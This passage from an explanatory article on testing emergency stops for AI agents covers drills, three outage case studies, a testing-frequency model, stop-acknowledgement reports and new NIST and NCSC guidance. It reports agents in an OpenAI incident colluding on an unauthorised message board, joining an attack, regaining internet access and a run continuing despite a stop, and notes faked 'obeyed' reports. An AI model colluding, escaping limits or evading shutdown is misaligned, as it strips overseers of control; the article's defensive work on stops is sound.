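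A full drill, which stops everything at once, can reveal that the settings service slows down when every cell contacts it together, or that two approvers are on the same flight. A partial drill may look successful only because healthy cells took over the work, which they can't do when every cell is down. Homeland Security Newswire proposes stand-down drills in which organisations test agents together. It cites an investigation of OpenAI's July incident by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A drill that stopped one of those agents would not have shown whether the others could continue its work.

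Under that proposal, agents would get no access to any system until the organisation was sure they would stop. This is a sensible condition for starting, but as permissions change, a pass becomes weaker evidence that an agent will stop. The software around the model also needs testing, because an agent might agree to stop while its harness, the program that connects it to files, accounts and tools, still lets it use them all.

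Full drills are rare because they interrupt real work and can cause the incident they are meant to prevent. Pan recommends holding one every quarter, at a quiet time. A company that never holds one first tests its authority to stop an agent in a real emergency, when any gaps do the most harm. An emergency also tests only the kind of stop it requires, so the company may learn that it can end an agent's process but not whether it can cut the network.

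### Three emergencies

Three well-known outages show different ways an emergency control can fall short. All involved ordinary software, but a stop for AI agents could fail in the same ways.

In September 2021, an upgrade to Compound, a lending service that runs as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, introduced a bug that let some users collect far more of its tokens than it owed them. Compound had an emergency role that could pause certain activities, such as new borrowing, but not the distribution of tokens. Fixing the bug required a vote of token holders and then a waiting period, about a week in all, while tokens worth tens of millions of dollars were at risk.

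This was a failure of authority because the emergency role, though genuine and usable by its holders, didn't cover the action causing the damage. To find the gap, someone would have had to list everything the program could do that might cause a loss and ask who could stop each one. Comparing lists of cells and permissions wouldn't have revealed it, because the role could do everything its designers had written down. For an AI agent, someone would list sending money, copying data and starting other agents, then look for a key that halts each.

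Compound's designers had a reason to keep the role narrow, since a broad one would have let a few people control other people's money. A power limited to pausing the distribution would have been much less risky, because nobody could have used it to take the tokens.

Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021, began with a maintenance command meant to assess the availability of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. According to Engadget's *Facebook explains how its October 4th outage started*, the command took the connections down instead. An audit system should have blocked it but failed because of a bug. BTW Media reports that Facebook acknowledged losing both normal and out-of-band access (a separate route meant for emergencies), so engineers had to restore the system on site.

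Those engineers had the authority they needed but couldn't reach the machines, so a permission check the previous day would have found nothing wrong. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that its work to keep intruders out had also slowed its own staff during the recovery. The company considered the tradeoff worthwhile because the defences make it much safer from day to day and such an outage should be rare. That judgement is reasonable when the delay only keeps a website offline for longer. If an agent were copying data behind the same defences, each hour of delay would add to the harm, which could easily outweigh the day-to-day security benefit.

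Facebook had practised losing a data centre or a whole region, but never the backbone. A company that tests its emergency stop only over a working network has the same gap in its drills. It should sometimes switch off the usual route and check whether responders can still stop the agents, or whether expiring permissions halt the cells without the responders.

Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025, happened mostly because a faulty policy change spread too fast. Two weeks earlier, Google had added new checks to Service Control, the program that applies its customers' quotas and policies. Google's incident report, reproduced on the software company Ventrata's status page, mentions a "red-button" that could turn the new checks off. Google had released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release.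 Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that a policy with blank fields then spread around the world within seconds and made the program crash repeatedly.

| Time after the start | Google's response |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating. |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause and are preparing the red button. |
| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out. |
| About 40 minutes | The rollout is complete and smaller regions begin to recover. |

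According to BTW Media's timeline, Google knew the cause for 30 of those 40 minutes. The bad policy had reached every region in seconds, while the remedy took about 15 minutes to roll out once it was ready. Larger regions needed up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, according to BestHub, because the many restarting copies of the program overloaded the databases they depended on.

Nothing in the timeline suggests that anyone lacked permission to press the button. Google might have saved much of the half hour by installing the button in every region beforehand and practising with it. The region-by-region release also resembles a common weakness in drills, where every check passes because the test never triggers the part that fails. A stop permission can likewise appear to work for years if nobody ever sends a stop order.

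### How often to test

A permission that worked in the last drill may have broken since. Suppose that a cell's stop permission breaks unnoticed at a rate of $r$ a month, and that engineers test it every $T$ months and repair what they find. The chance of a break between two tests is about $rT$. A break happens halfway through the interval on average, so it lasts for about half of it, and the permission is broken for a share of the time equal to about

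$$\frac{rT}{2}.$$

If $r$ is 0.02, the share is 3 per cent with quarterly tests and 12 per cent with yearly ones, though the exact yearly figure is about 11 per cent because the approximation gets worse as $rT$ grows. This may be tolerable for one cell, but the chance that the whole stop works is much lower with 40 cells that break independently.

| Testing | Share of time one cell's permission is broken | Chance that all 40 work |
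|---|---|---|
| Yearly drill | 12% | Under 1% |
| Quarterly drill | 3% | 30% |
| Nightly check that finds 80% of breaks, with a quarterly drill for the rest | 0.6% | 78% |
| Nightly check that finds every break | 0.03% | 99% |

The last row isn't achievable, because a nightly check can't find every kind of break. The third row is realistic and shows why a company needs both methods. Without the nightly check, common mistakes would stay in place for weeks. The drills catch the fifth of breaks that the check misses, which would otherwise build up until nearly 5 per cent of the cells had one after a year. A shared template would make the cells more likely to fail together, as with the original permissions.

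The right interval depends on the price of a test. Let $c$ be the cost of testing one cell, $\lambda$ the number of emergencies a month, and $D$ the loss if the stop fails in that cell. Testing costs $c/T$ a month and broken permissions cost $\lambda D rT/2$, and the total is lowest at

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda D r}}.$$

With one emergency every two years, a loss of $1 million and a drill that costs $2,000 per cell, the best interval between drills is about 2.2 months. An automatic check that costs 10 cents should run twice a day. A rough estimate of the loss $D$ is good enough for planning because the best testing frequency grows only with the square root of $D$. If the true loss is four times the estimate, the company should test twice as often.

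The formula assumes that emergencies arrive at random, but the same change may both break the stop permission and cause an emergency. In July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access through a service that the company had just rebuilt. If an engineer rebuilds a cell and accidentally opens a way out for the agents, the same rebuild may have removed the stop permission. A company should therefore run the quick checks whenever it opens a cell, changes a template or renames a role, and use scheduled checks only as a fallback. It shouldn't let agents into a cell that fails the checks.

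Engineers can use drill records to estimate $r$ instead of guessing it. With 40 cells and $r=0.02$, a quarterly drill should find about 2.4 broken permissions. If engineers keep finding eight, $r$ is more than three times the assumed value, and they should probably look for the process that keeps breaking permissions before adding more drills.

### What a cell should send back

If testing misses a gap in authority, the responder's next chance to find it is in the minutes after the stop order. The console has to show every cell in the inventory as "obeyed", "refused" or "silent", and raise an alarm for anything except "obeyed". A cell should report "obeyed" only once its agents have halted, because a stop can still fail after the cell receives the order. The report should also include the order's serial number, so that nobody mistakes a report on an earlier order for a report on the current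 one.

A refusal should come with a reason, because the remedies differ.

| Report | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, unknown key | Nobody installed the public key | Use another key that the cell trusts |
| Refused, stale | A slow clock or a delayed order | Send a fresh order |
| Refused, not authorised | The key's scope omits this cell or action | Call the holder of a broader key |
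| Refused, local policy | An exemption or a missing approver | Call the cell's owner |
| Silent | A crash, a broken route or an intruder | Cut the cell's network or power from outside |

Reports like these could have shown OpenAI at once why its training run in September kept going.

A cell that doesn't respond to a stop order is the hardest to interpret, because its agents may have stopped or may be working normally. The console needs a deadline for responses, which can be based on past drills. If 99 per cent of cells reported within eight seconds in those drills, an alarm at ten seconds will rarely be false. The console should separately list cells that were offline before the order, so that responders don't spend the first minutes investigating them.

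An intruder who controls a cell can make it report "obeyed", so the console should compare each report with evidence from outside the cell, such as whether the cell's requests to the model have stopped. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga similarly wants companies to keep the logs of the systems that agents act on out of the agents' reach, and to treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim that needs evidence.

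Acknowledgements also come only from places connected to the console. CrowdStrike's tool for shutting down rogue agents, for example, works only through gateways the customer has connected to it. An agent that reaches the network by another route never receives the stop, so it sends no refusal, and nobody notices its silence because no reply was expected. The display could show that every gateway applied the stop while that agent kept running. Buyers of such a tool should therefore ask what share of their agents' traffic passes through connected gateways.

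### Official guidance

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a voluntary guide to incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits during training or evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the guide's ten practices. It says operators should build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, hold drills, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in how people set up the controls. During an incident, operators should automatically shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. Before restarting, they should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits, shutdown mechanisms and permission restrictions work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by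 replaying it.

The test before restarting is valuable because repairs often change permissions. After the July incident, for instance, a company in OpenAI's position might have rebuilt its clusters, and each rebuilt cluster would need the stop key's permissions again. The "permission restrictions" in that list limit what the agents may do, so an operator could confirm all of them without checking whether its responders' keys work in the new clusters. The operator should read "shutdown mechanisms" as including the authority of those keys in every cell.

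The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should test their controls with both people and AI systems before deployment and hire independent auditors. The agencies also call for shutdown policies that apply when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. Such a policy would have covered OpenAI's unmonitored evaluations in July. The recommended drills matter most for finding missing authority, because tests at deployment and after an incident would both miss a permission that breaks during a year without incidents.

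Mitiga's executive objects that the guide lists four layers to monitor (the model, its harness, the host machine and the network) but omits identities, access grants and API tokens. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in finding such omissions. But the omitted layer is where missing authority shows up, because a company can see there which keys its systems accept and for what. The guide does advise operators to limit agents' access and to revoke credentials that agents have obtained. The executive also notes that the guide classes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as "instructed", which excludes them from its definition of a control incident. A stop should work for instructed actions as well as control incidents, and a drill can use the same order for both.

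According to Infosecurity Magazine, Britain's NCSC had published its own interim advice on August 20, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. The NCSC wants operators to be able to halt agents immediately when someone detects or reports an incident, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. This is demanding, given that Google needed about 40 minutes to put its red button into effect. Commenting on the advice, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx compares an agent to a user who works nights and weekends, and says that someone must be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting".

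The NCSC also advises operators to make it easy for third parties to tell which organisation an agent belongs to. If an agent's requests carry the company's name and a contact address, an outsider who still receives them after a stop can alert the company within minutes that the stop missed something. Hugging Face had no such identifying information in July.

The American agencies ask companies to voluntarily share information about near-misses, which are events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A drill in which three cells fail to stop might not qualify, because no agent has done anything wrong. Companies should report such failures anyway. Results from many companies would show how fast stop permissions break and whether a quarterly drill is frequent enough.
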